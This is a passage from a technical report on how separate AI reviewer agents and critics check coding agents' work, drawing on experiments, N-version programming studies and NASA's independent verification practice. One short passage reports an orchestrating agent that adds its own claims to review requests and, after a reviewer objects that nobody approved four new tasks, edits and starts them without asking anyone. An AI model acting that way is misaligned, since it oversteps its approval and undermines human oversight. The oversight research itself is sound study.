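| Same-model reviewer, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 67,400 |
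| Same-model reviewer, code in view from the start | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 76,400 |
| Same-model reviewer, both phases | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 125,900 |
| Other provider's reviewer, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 69,800 |

Each percentage is the share of seeded faults detected, and the average weights all services equally. The same-model reviewer with both phases missed 10 of the 230 faults, while the working agent's tests missed 34.

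Sion and April had registered the comparison between these two conditions as a main hypothesis before the experiment. The reviewer detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the working agent did, the working agent detected one more often, and they tied on the other 34. A result this uneven would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.006), but it rests on 12 faults. On the loan service, both sets of tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

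In the payment service, a customer's software attaches a key to each payment request so that sending the request twice doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification ties the key to the customer. A seeded fault tied it to the login session instead, so a customer who lost the connection, logged in again and retried could pay twice. The working agent wrote this part of the program correctly in every run but never tested it. Its tests missed this fault and a similar one, about moving through pages of results, in all ten attempts, while the reviewer detected them in six of ten.

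All 15 of the working agent's programs were correct, so the reviewers had no real errors to find. The detection rates show how well each set of tests would catch a mistake later introduced into a correct program. They are little evidence of how often a reviewer catches a mistake the working agent has already made.

### Fresh context or more effort

Sion and April attribute the improvement to the reviewer's fresh context, but the reviewer also had more tokens, a role devoted to testing, and the altered programs to practice on. No condition had the working agent spend the same extra effort in its original conversation. Part of the gain may therefore come from more testing rather than from fresh context.

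In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6, then compared the same model's reviews of them under different conditions.

| Review | Share of errors found | Share of findings that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the original session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| A second time, in the original session | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Once, in a fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |

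On a score combining both measures, the fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but it did not clearly beat a single review there. Another review in the same context therefore doesn't seem to help, which supports Sion and April's interpretation. However, the advantage of a fresh context over one self-check is unproven. Song had to exclude a third of the self-review data because the records might not have been unedited model output. Including it would have made the difference between the fresh session and the single review statistically significant.

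GPT-5.5, the reviewer from the other provider, did worse than the same-model reviewer on 13 faults and better on none. This is harder to interpret because the experiment had only one model from each provider, so a difference in ability could have hidden any benefit of using a different provider. GPT-5.5 also used little more than half as many tokens. The result is a reason not to assume that a different model will be a better reviewer, but it doesn't show that using different models has no benefit.

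### When reading the code misleads the reviewer

Sion and April concluded that tests written from the specification were responsible for most detections. When the same-model reviewer used both phases, the first phase alone made 27 detections and the second alone made 7, while both phases caught the other 186. But the second phase started with the first phase's tests already in place, so there was little left to find. In the separate conditions, the reviewer that saw the code from the start did slightly better, at 93.7 percent against 90.6.

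This comparison favors reading the code, because the code was always correct. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied faulty code in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five AI models, most of them small, write programs for short tasks and kept only the faulty ones, excluding faults that were very easy to detect. Tests that the same models then wrote from the task description alone detected about 25 percent of the faults, compared with about 14 percent when a model wrote the tests after the faulty program in the same conversation.

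Starting a new session did not solve the problem if the session included the code. Adding the faulty program to the task description in a new session lowered detection by an average of 13.2 percentage points. Once the models had the code, the task description made little difference.

This was probably because the models treated the program's behavior as correct. Many tests ran the faulty part of a program but listed its wrong output as the expected result. Tests written from the description ran the faulty parts less often in many cases, but detected more faults because their expected results were better. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their tests did not remove the disadvantage. With the extra check, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 and still detected fewer faults.

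A reviewer can't know in advance whether the code is correct. Sion and April require the reviewer to write and finalize one set of tests before reading the code, which keeps faulty code from influencing those tests. The reviewer can then use the code to look for gaps. An acceptance criterion could mislead a reviewer in a similar way, although Konstantinou and colleagues tested only the effect of code.

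### Open questions and blocked programs

Writing tests from the specification also exposed gaps in it. In the document service, Sion and April had deliberately left five points undecided. They report on two: whether an empty payment key is valid, and how the rule to ignore capitalization applies to letters outside the basic English alphabet.

| Reviewer | Asked about the empty key | Asked about other alphabets |
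|---|---|---|
| Same model, specification only | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 runs |
| Same model, both phases | 5 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 runs |

The working agent never raised either question. Neither did the reviewer that saw the code from the start, probably because the code already implemented some answer to both. The other provider's reviewer started from the specification and also raised neither, so starting there was not enough by itself. No reviewer asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents. A person would have to decide that, and it affects privacy more than the other two questions do.

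Reviewers sometimes made the mistake of answering an open question themselves, as the working agent did when it chose seven days' notice for the pharmacy. Between 0.7 and 2.3 percent of their tests were false oracles, meaning tests that reject correct behavior. Most of these required something the specification left undecided, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the computer can't encode.

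Even a low rate of false oracles can often block correct programs if one failed test stops a release. If 0.7 percent of tests are wrong, a set of 100 has about an even chance of containing at least one wrong test. The table shows how often each set of tests blocked one of the 15 correct programs. A defect in the experiment's software increased these counts, so Sion and April recalculated them after correcting it.

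| Who wrote the tests | Genuine false oracles | Programs blocked, as first measured | Programs blocked, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working agent | 0.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Same-model reviewer, specification only | 1.9% | 13 | 6 |
| Same-model reviewer, code in view from the start | 1.0% | 11 | 6 |
| Same-model reviewer, both phases | 0.7% | 14 | 8 |
| Other provider's reviewer, both phases | 2.3% | 4 | 0 |

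The most thorough reviewer would therefore have stopped more than half of the correct programs, so someone has to examine each objection before it can block a release.

The defect affected tests written to run repeatedly with different inputs. The software ran them without any input, so they failed on every program, including the correct reference version. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 reviewer tests that Sion and April had first counted as invalid. They had excluded invalid tests from the detection rates, so correcting the defect slightly increased the reviewers' lead.

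In one run, the working agent helped reveal the problem by replying that the reviewer's tests were failing because the software had called them without their inputs. It left its program unchanged. Letting the working agent dispute findings was useful here, but it could also dismiss a valid one. Sion and April could not measure how often that happens because no program contained a real error.

### Seventeen ways of checking

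Zhang and colleagues tested seven coding models on harder tasks. About 30 came from Terminal-Bench, where an agent types commands to complete jobs such as setting up a web server, and about 30 came from SWE-bench Verified. The models tried each task three times under each of 17 checking methods. Without any of these methods, they completed an average of 55.1 percent of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

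In 13 of the methods, the working agent checked its own work, prompted by an instruction at the start, reminders as it worked, or a message when it tried to finish. In the other four, a separate agent called the critic ran the finished work, tested it and returned its findings. The same inexpensive model, Qwen3.7-Plus, was the critic for all seven coding models.

| Method | Change on Terminal-Bench, in points | Change on SWE-bench Verified, in points | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench Verified |
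|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start (2 versions) | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03 to 1.08 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Reminders during the work (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90 to 1.12 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Message on finishing (8) | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | Up to 1.76 | Up to 1.56 |
| Separate critic (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

Costs are given as multiples of the cost without the method, and include the critic and the corrections that followed its review. The critic added little to the cost, partly because its output cost $1.19 per million tokens, compared with $5.37 for the most expensive coding models.

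In the most successful form of self-checking, an agent that tried to finish or had used 80 percent of its time received a message that an automated check had found the task incomplete, though no check had been run. The message raised accuracy by 6.0 and 6.2 points, nearly as much as the best critic on SWE-bench Verified. But agents often worked for another 12 to 19 steps without knowing what was wrong, so this approach cost much more than a critic's specific objection.

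Self-checking also damaged some finished work. In one task, an agent had to set up a website that published files from two branches of a project. After a message asking it to check again, it published trial content to test the site, left that content in place, and failed a task it had completed without the message. The critic could create temporary files elsewhere but was not allowed to change the work.

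In another task, the agent had to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contained an internet address. It assumed the date came after the address, and its own tests made the same assumption and passed. The critic tried a line with the date first, found that the pattern missed it, and sent the example back to the agent, which corrected the pattern. This is the clearest case in either experiment of a reviewer correcting a misreading that the working agent had built into its tests.

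The agent did not always fix the faults that the critic correctly identified. On a task about canceling several jobs at once, the critic confirmed that the program failed to clean up properly, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before repairing the fault. In the standard arrangement, the critic never checked the agent's corrections, unlike the Space Station reviewers, who had to sign a report before anyone could close it. Allowing a second round of review raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 62.7 to 65.6 percent and cost per attempt from $0.47 to $0.61. Four critics in a single round reached 65.8 percent for $0.62, because the agent received all their objections together.

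The critic ran on a different model from every working agent, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a fresh context from that of a different model. Two of the coding models were made by Qwen, as was the critic. They gained more than average from the critic on Terminal-Bench but less than average on SWE-bench Verified, so the results don't consistently support choosing a critic from another developer.

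### What the critic was shown

The four critic methods differed in what the critics saw and how they reviewed it. Some critics saw only the task and the agent's changes, while others also saw a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. Some listed the task's requirements first, while others were told to also look for the agent's assumptions and claims, and to try to disprove each one. The table gives the final accuracy because one method had a slightly different starting point.

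| What the critic saw | What guided its checks | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only | The task | 62.0% | 77.5% |
| Changes only | The task and the agent's claims | 62.7% | 76.0% |
| Changes and full record | The task | 64.6% | 74.9% |
| Changes and full record | The task and the agent's claims | 63.5% | 77.0% |

The best method on Terminal-Bench was the worst on SWE-bench Verified. A critic that reads the working agent's reasoning is less technically independent by Sion and April's definition, yet it did slightly better on Terminal-Bench, although it was instructed not to trust that reasoning. Looking for claims to disprove also had no consistent effect.

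These differences are small. Each average comes from about 600 attempts, so chance alone could produce gaps of two or three points. If the differences are real, the kind of task may explain them. Setting up a server can involve actions that a list of changed files doesn't show, and the critic can find these in the full record. A bug fix in SWE-bench Verified is usually contained in the changes, so the record may add little except the agent's mistaken reasons for making them. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They recommend showing the critic only the task and the changes, because the full record raised the critic's own cost by 29 to 43 percent without consistently helping.

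A simpler explanation for the critic's larger gains on Terminal-Bench is that agents failed more often there. The critic reduced the failures it could have prevented by almost the same proportion on both benchmarks, roughly 13 to 23 percent.

A third set of 18 tasks asked for things people look at or use, such as games and animated scenes. People compared results produced with and without each review method, not knowing which was which. Reviewed results won more often than they lost, by 21.2 percentage points when the critic saw only the changes and by 13.2 points when it also saw the full record. Requiring the critic to look at the running result raised these margins to 23.8 and 21.6 points, which removed most of the disadvantage of reading the record. Critics with the full record may have relied on it instead of looking at the result.

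One model, Qwen3.8-Max, accounts for much of these margins. Without it, the first margin falls from 21.2 to about 11 points and the second from 13.2 to under 4.

### Criteria that the working agent proposed

Sion and April's framework includes a "Verification Contract", a document close to a set of acceptance criteria. It lists what someone must demonstrate before release and what evidence would be enough. An agent on the reviewing side may draft it, and a person approves it before any code exists. But the experiment gave the reviewers finished specifications, which Sion and April or other models had written with care, and did not produce any contracts. Zhang and colleagues' critic wrote its own checklist from the task and never saw one that the working agent had proposed.

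In both experiments, a reviewer could find the right answer by reading the specification or the task. The log-search task did not say that the date had to follow the address, so a careful reader could notice that the agent had added this condition. The pharmacy's delivery time, by contrast, appears nowhere in the pharmacist's request. To measure how often reviewers catch errors in proposed criteria, researchers would have to plant errors in the criteria, including some that a reviewer couldn't find from the request alone.

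The closest evidence comes from *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, in which one agent wrote specifications, plans and task lists, and a reviewer agent checked each document against a fixed list of defects. Across four projects, the first review reported at least one defect serious enough to block the work in 15 of 20 documents, including every specification. Several types of defect concerned criteria or unrequested decisions.

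| Defect that the reviewer reported as blocking | Times cited |
|---|---|
| An acceptance criterion depends on someone's opinion | 11 |
| Nobody can run the check as written | 9 |
| The specification omits a decision the person approved | 8 |
| The specification makes a decision of its own | 6 |

The last of these could describe the pharmacy's seven days. There was no answer key, so nobody knows how many of the reported defects were real or how many the reviewer missed. The reviewer found nothing wrong in only 5 of 111 reviews, although its instructions said to expect that result most of the time. This low rate could mean that the documents were poor or that the reviewer objected too readily.

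The reviewer also lacked managerial independence as Sion and April define it, because the agent in charge of the project started each review and wrote the request. That agent was supposed to send only the document's location and type. In 39 of 81 recorded requests, it added its own text, such as summaries of earlier findings and claims that it had already corrected them. In one project, the reviewer objected that nobody had approved four new tasks. The agent in charge edited the tasks and started them within two minutes, without asking anyone. Abdo and Brom, who designed and ran the workflow, suggest having ordinary software write the review requests and require approval for added tasks, but they have not tested either change.

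## Why separate reviewers miss the same errors

A second reviewer is useful only for catching errors that the first one misses. Reviewers who work separately may still miss the same errors, because some are hard for everyone to see. The best-known evidence comes from a study of programmers. Knight and Leveson showed in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) that programs written separately from one specification failed together about ten times as often as independence would predict.

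### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The experiment tested an assumption behind N-version programming, a way of protecting a system against software faults. Several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million. If they all fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help.

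John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. The specification called for a program that would read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile by checking 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same one million random tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

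Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

To find out whether chance could explain this, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate P, the probability that two or more would fail on the same test if their failures were independent. They then compared the observed number of joint failures, K, with the expected number, nP:

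z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

Here n is one million and K, the observed number of joint failures, is 1,255. If failures were independent, the failure rates would imply about 126 joint failures. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations above that (z = 100.51). A z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

### Why the programs failed together

The programs contained 45 faults, and about half of these involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. That works in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the programs gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but other programmers checked for only one of these. One program with this fault failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first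 failed in all 37 of those cases.

Knight and Leveson thought the shared errors came from programmers misunderstanding geometry or the way computers handle numbers. They did not blame the specification, because an earlier project had used it and they had corrected the problems that came up. Some parts of a problem may also be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Testing may remove careless slips more easily than misconceptions, which would leave mostly shared faults in the finished programs.

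The shared faults probably did not come from students talking to each other, because those in the first analysis all involved programs from both universities. The shared company habits that worried the 1993 committee cannot explain them either. Experience did not clearly prevent shared faults, since the programmer with the most experience of real-time software wrote a program that had several faults in common with others.

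### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the engineers who had proposed N-version programming, criticized the experiment, as did three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

| Criticism | Reply |
|---|---|
| The students worked casually and tested too little | Their programs failed on 0.07 percent of inputs on average, against 27 percent in one of the UCLA experiments |
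| The problem was too small, with a specification of 6 pages against 64 in a later UCLA experiment | The longer specification prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ |
| Identical faults were rare in the later UCLA experiment | Different faults can cause failures on the same input, and the UCLA team published no test of independence |
| Programs that fail in different ways do not agree on a wrong answer | A system that produces no answer has also failed, and voting on each result separately gave the same findings |

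Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the UCLA tests may have been deliberately difficult, so the comparison of failure rates is weak. Their best reply is a later NASA-led experiment in which four universities produced 20 programs. One of the critics took part, and the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The last criticism applies more strongly to reviewers than to aircraft. An aircraft needs an answer immediately, but when two reviewers disagree about a criterion, someone can stop and investigate, so the danger is that both approve the same mistake.

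Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion about N-version programming to the program they had studied. Their critics believed that stricter development methods would make failures independent, but had no data to show it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for the most critical software, where failures have to be extremely rare.

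### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, asked 23 AI models to implement the 1986 specification in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further tests, 27 of those 48 never failed, but at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

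The most common mistake was again geometric. Programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second a radius of 5. A program with this fault would wrongly conclude that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

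Voting still helped. Single programs failed an average of 387 times, and groups of three failed an average of 131 times. But one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other 47 averaged 173. Voting works well when one program fails alone, but it did little about the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

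### What a second reviewer adds

The same reasoning applies to review. Suppose each of two reviewers misses an error with probability m, and their misses have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss gives no information about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same errors. The probability that both miss an error is:

P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

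The first term is the probability that both reviewers miss an error if their misses are independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. With m = 0.2 and r = 0, the probability that both miss it is 0.04. With r = 0.5, it is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12. The table applies the formula to 100 errors, of which the first reviewer misses 20.

| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Additional errors the second reviewer catches |
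|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of additional errors the second reviewer finds. If the review costs the same, each of those errors costs twice as much to find. A manager who assumes the reviewers are independent will also expect 4 errors to remain when 12 do.

A weaker second reviewer can be the better choice if it misses different errors from the first. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20 of 100 errors. A second reviewer that misses 40 percent of errors, independently of the first, leaves 8 undetected. One that misses only 20 percent, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's, leaves 12.

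Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never communicate. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors are ordinary ones that each reviewer misses 10 percent of the time, and 20 are hard ones that each misses 60 percent of the time. Each reviewer still misses 20 errors on average. But the average number missed by both is 0.8 ordinary errors plus 7.2 hard ones, a total of 8, which is twice the 4 expected if their misses were independent. The differences in difficulty alone produce a correlation of 0.25. Eckhardt and Lee gave this general explanation for N-version programming in 1985.

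### How often language models miss the same errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) directly measured errors that both reviewers missed, using the same 150 planted errors as the earlier comparison of fresh and original sessions. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, reviewed it in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 reviewed it separately. Neither saw the original request.

| | GPT-5.4 found the error | GPT-5.4 missed the error |
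|---|---|---|
| Claude found the error | 35 | 21 |
| Claude missed the error | 29 | 65 |

If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 errors instead of 65. The counts imply a correlation of about 0.31.

Together, Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors, or 57 percent, while two Claude reviews found 64, or 43 percent. Claude's results ranged from 29 errors to 56 between runs, but every mixed pair found more than any pair of Claude reviews. This could be because GPT-5.4 differed from Claude or because it was a better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and chance could explain the difference.

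These figures are approximate because the software that matched findings to planted errors could credit a model for naming the right line without identifying the problem.

Both models were poor at finding omissions. Claude found 48 percent of the factual errors but only 19 percent of the missing functions. GPT-5.4 found 58 percent and 21 percent, even though it had the original request in this comparison. Missing functions are probably among the hard errors that separate reviewers tend to miss together, and a missing acceptance criterion may be equally hard to find.

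*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family share so much training that a second reviewer adds almost nothing. This seems too pessimistic given Song's data, in which two reviews by Claude together found at least eight more errors than any single review.

Studies of other tasks have also found shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while random guessing would have produced 33 percent. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

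In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and simulated voting among groups of three programs. Groups from the same model achieved 27 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups that mixed models achieved 44 percent. No mixed pair of models beat the strongest single model. The programs failed together more often on inputs at the limits of what they had to handle, such as the largest permitted value.

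In this study, stronger models shared fewer failures with the others, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. The two studies used different measures: Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same tests. The weaker models also shared simple faults that the strongest models avoided, such as using a slow method that ran out of time. It is therefore unclear whether better models will make more or less independent reviewers.

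### Why models favor work like their own

Shared mistakes also affect how models judge each other. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as a judge, counting an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake.

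In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine judge models whether other models' written answers were right, without giving the judges an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71 percent of answers from a small Qwen model and 67 percent from a large Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate in a separate multiple-choice test. All nine judges scored models higher when those models' mistakes resembled their own. After the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.35 to 0.65.

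Earlier research had found that models favor their own output. Goel and colleagues found that they also favor the output of similar models, so switching to a different reviewer model may not remove the bias. In the pharmacy's case, a reviewer from any company is likely to find seven days' notice reasonable if it would have chosen that number itself.

Models are not always worse at reviewing their own work. On Song's technical documents, reviewers from other companies did better than Claude under every condition, but on code that Claude had written, Claude in a fresh session scored best because it raised fewer false alarms. Each category had only ten items, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a model is always lenient when it reviews its own work.

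### What reduces shared misses

A fresh context may not change which errors a model can find. Song took all the errors found by at least one of two reviews and measured the share found by both. This overlap was 60 percent between a Claude review in the original session and one in a fresh session, about the same as between two reviews of the same kind. Between Claude and GPT-5.4, it was 46 percent. Overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds, so the comparison is only suggestive. Starting a fresh session takes little effort and is worth doing, but repeating the review in several fresh sessions of one model does not make the reviews independent.

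There is better evidence that using a different model helps find different errors, but the gain is uncertain. Sion and April found that another provider's model detected no additional faults. When Song repeated the analysis on an older set of 649 faulty answers, reviews by two different models found only 0.5 percentage points more than two reviews by the same model, a difference that could be due to chance. The second model also has to be capable. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

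Giving reviewers different instructions is a poor substitute for using different models. When Nogueira and colleagues told models to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution, the models' programs still failed together about as often. Telling reviewers to look for different kinds of fault may work better. In a small security audit, Song had models take the role of an attacker, a defender or a system designer, and their findings overlapped by only 23 percent on average, though nobody checked whether the findings were real.

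Giving a reviewer different information can help in two ways. Konstantinou and colleagues' results suggest that withholding the code keeps its mistakes from influencing the reviewer's tests. Supplying a missing fact, such as the pharmacy's delivery time, can make a hard error easy to find. No experiment has measured how much such facts help reviewers of proposed criteria, but for errors that depend on a missing fact, the information probably matters more than the choice of model.

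The sources of information also have to be separate. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite-data project in which two checks used the same table of status codes. An error in the table affected both checks, so they could not disagree about a code. Someone found the problem only by looking at the cases behind a surprising result. In 640 of the 769 cases, the software had matched one catalogue's code for an impact or landing with another's code for a different kind of event, most often a docking or attachment.

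A different method can catch errors that careful readers all miss. Heitmeyer's consistency checker, for example, found contradictions in the A-7 requirements that two teams of experts had missed. More testing may not catch such errors, because test designers may forget the same cases as the programmers. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. A formal check of stated properties doesn't rely on people to think of the cases, but it would pass the pharmacy's seven-day rule because the rule contradicts nothing else in the specification.

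Only someone who knows the real need can supply what the specification leaves out. Sion and April argue that checking a program against its specification cannot close the gap between the specification and what people need, and they leave that judgment to a human. But a programmer who has never dealt with the pharmacy's supplier is no better able than a reviewer agent to object to seven days, while a pharmacist who places the orders might notice the mistake immediately.

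## A review procedure for an agent's proposed criteria, worked through

A pharmacist can correct the seven days' notice only if someone points it out. NASA's reviewers have a routine for finding such decisions in a specification and taking them to people who can settle them. A reviewer agent could follow much of this routine, though some steps work differently when the specification's author is also software.

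### How NASA reviews requirements today

NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), the technical framework for its reviewers, sets objectives and lets each team choose its methods. The software handbook adds rules on independence, risk and reporting. The handbook's change log shows that NASA added AI content to some pages in 2025, so the formal "shall" requirements are a better guide to NASA's practice than the advice around them.

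Reviewers first choose what to examine, because the developers outnumber them by orders of magnitude, according to NASA's *8.06*, a handbook page on overseeing reviewers. Whitman and Starn, in *Adaptive Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Reduces Risk of Software Impacting Safety*, describe how about 100 reviewers cover the six development programs behind NASA's Artemis Moon missions. They score each capability of a spacecraft or ground system on three scales:

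- Consequence: the worst that could happen if the capability fails.
- Software's role: how much the capability depends on software to work, or to detect a failure and recover from it.
- Likelihood: how probable software defects are, given the complexity of the task and the developer's practices.

The consequence and the software's role determine the target confidence, which is how sure NASA needs to be. The likelihood of defects determines the inherent confidence, which is how much trust the developer's work deserves before any review. The reviewers' job is to close the gap:

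Required confidence = target confidence − inherent confidence

If there is no gap, the capability needs no review. These figures measure how thoroughly reviewers have looked for problems, and do not predict how often the software will fail. The scores change as reviewers learn more, so the Artemis teams make new plans every three months and move people where the remaining risk is highest. Whitman and Starn work for SAIC, a contractor that supplies reviewers, and they describe the method but do not test it.

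For each capability, reviewers ask about intended behavior, forbidden behavior and behavior when something goes wrong. They turn these questions into objectives narrow enough to check. In one of Whitman and Starn's examples, the objective is to show that a runaway heater can't damage sensitive instruments. To meet it, the design must include a thermostat or keep runaway heating below the instruments' limits, and the tests must show that the system detects the fault and recovers. After the analysis, the reviewers write a conclusion that summarizes the evidence and how confident they are. Unresolved discrepancy reports lower that confidence.

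Another reviewer must check any issue report rated at one of the two highest severity levels before the project receives it. NASA's *SWE-179* requires the project manager to answer every issue and track it until it is closed. The accompanying advice suggests marking each issue as accepted, deferred or rejected, with a reason for the last two.

The table gives an equivalent for each step when the reviewer is an AI agent.

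| Step | NASA's reviewers | Reviewer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to examine | Score capabilities by risk | Score the task by the harm a wrong criterion could do |
| Form an independent view | Build up their own account of the system and its goals | Write its own criteria from the request |
| Compare | Trace each requirement to a higher-level one and to the customer's needs | Match its list with the working agent's |
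| Judge quality | Check that requirements are correct, consistent, complete, traceable and testable | Apply Easterbrook's six checks |
| Report | File discrepancy reports | File ranked findings |
| Resolve | Confirm that the project has dealt with each issue | Recheck the revised criteria after a person has answered questions of intent |

### A constructed example: deleting old accounts

The following example is constructed. It shows how the steps fit together, but it is no evidence of how well they work.

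A manager at an online shop asks an agent to delete customer accounts that have been inactive for two years, except those under legal hold. A legal hold is an instruction to preserve records that a lawsuit or investigation may need. The working agent plans a program that runs every night, and proposes seven acceptance criteria:

1. The program deletes every account that has been inactive for two years.
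2. The program keeps any account whose legal-hold flag is set in the customer database.
3. The program deletes an account on the day it reaches two years of inactivity.
4. On that day, the customer receives a warning email and has 30 days to keep the account by logging in.
5. Deleted accounts no longer appear in the customer search.
6. The program does not noticeably slow the website.
7. After each run, the program logs the number of accounts it deleted.

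This task should get a full review. It scores high for consequence on NASA's scales, because the shop can't recover an account once its backups expire, and destroying records under legal hold could break the law. It also scores high for the software's role, because nobody looks at each deletion. The likelihood of an error is uncertain, but in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* the reviewer reported a blocking defect in every specification on first reading.

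The Space Station researchers worked too slowly to analyze every requirement. A reviewer agent can read seven criteria in seconds, so it has no reason to skip the ones that look harmless, the way the Shuttle program skipped the faulty Intelsat routine. For agents, the risk score is more useful for deciding how much time a person should spend on the review.

### The reviewer writes its own criteria first

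The reviewer agent receives the manager's exact request and a list of the fields in the customer database. It does not see the working agent's criteria, conversation or code. It answers NASA's three questions with four criteria:

- Intended behavior: the program permanently removes the record of any account with no activity for two years.
- Forbidden behavior: the program never removes an account with activity in the past two years.
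- Forbidden behavior: the program never removes an account whose legal-hold flag is set.
- Behavior under faults: if the program can't read the legal-hold flags, it removes nothing.

It also notes that the database stores the dates of each customer's last login and last purchase, and that the request doesn't specify which counts as activity.

The reviewer writes its own criteria before reviewing the agent's. This step copies the Space Station reviewers, who built their own model of the bus. Konstantinou and colleagues' results on tests give it some experimental support, but nobody has tested whether it helps a reviewer find more errors in proposed criteria.

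The comparison with human reviewers is weak here because two agents that share a model may make the same assumption even in separate contexts. In this example, both agents saw a legal-hold flag in the database and assumed it was complete.

### Comparing the lists

The reviewer now reads the seven proposed criteria and sorts the differences.

The reviewer's list covers legal-hold flags that the program can't read, which the working agent's list omits. The working agent's list adds the warning email, the website's speed and the log. For deletion, the reviewer requires the program to remove the record, while the working agent requires only that the account disappear from the search. A program could meet the working agent's easier criterion by hiding the accounts without deleting them.

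Where the lists agree, the reviewer writes down any assumption they share. Both rely on the legal-hold flag, which the request doesn't mention. The Cassini analysts also found many unwritten assumptions.

Comparing separate readings exposed disagreements on the Space Station too, but agreement between agents is weaker evidence than agreement between people. If a company had ten copies of one model write criteria, all ten might rely on the flag.

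### Six checks and ranked findings

The reviewer then applies the six checks to the working agent's list. It ranks its findings on a scale adapted from NASA's *7.27*, a handbook page that defines five severity levels, from catastrophic (1) to editorial (5). NASA lets projects adapt the definitions. Here, level 1 means permanent loss of records that the shop must keep, level 2 means the program fails at its main purpose or harms customers, and level 4 means inconvenience. The example has one fault for each check, but the faults in a real draft would be spread less evenly.

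| Severity | Check | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completeness | No criterion covers a run in which the program can't read the legal-hold flags, so it might treat every account as free of holds |
| 2 | Clarity | "Inactive" could mean no logins, no purchases or neither |
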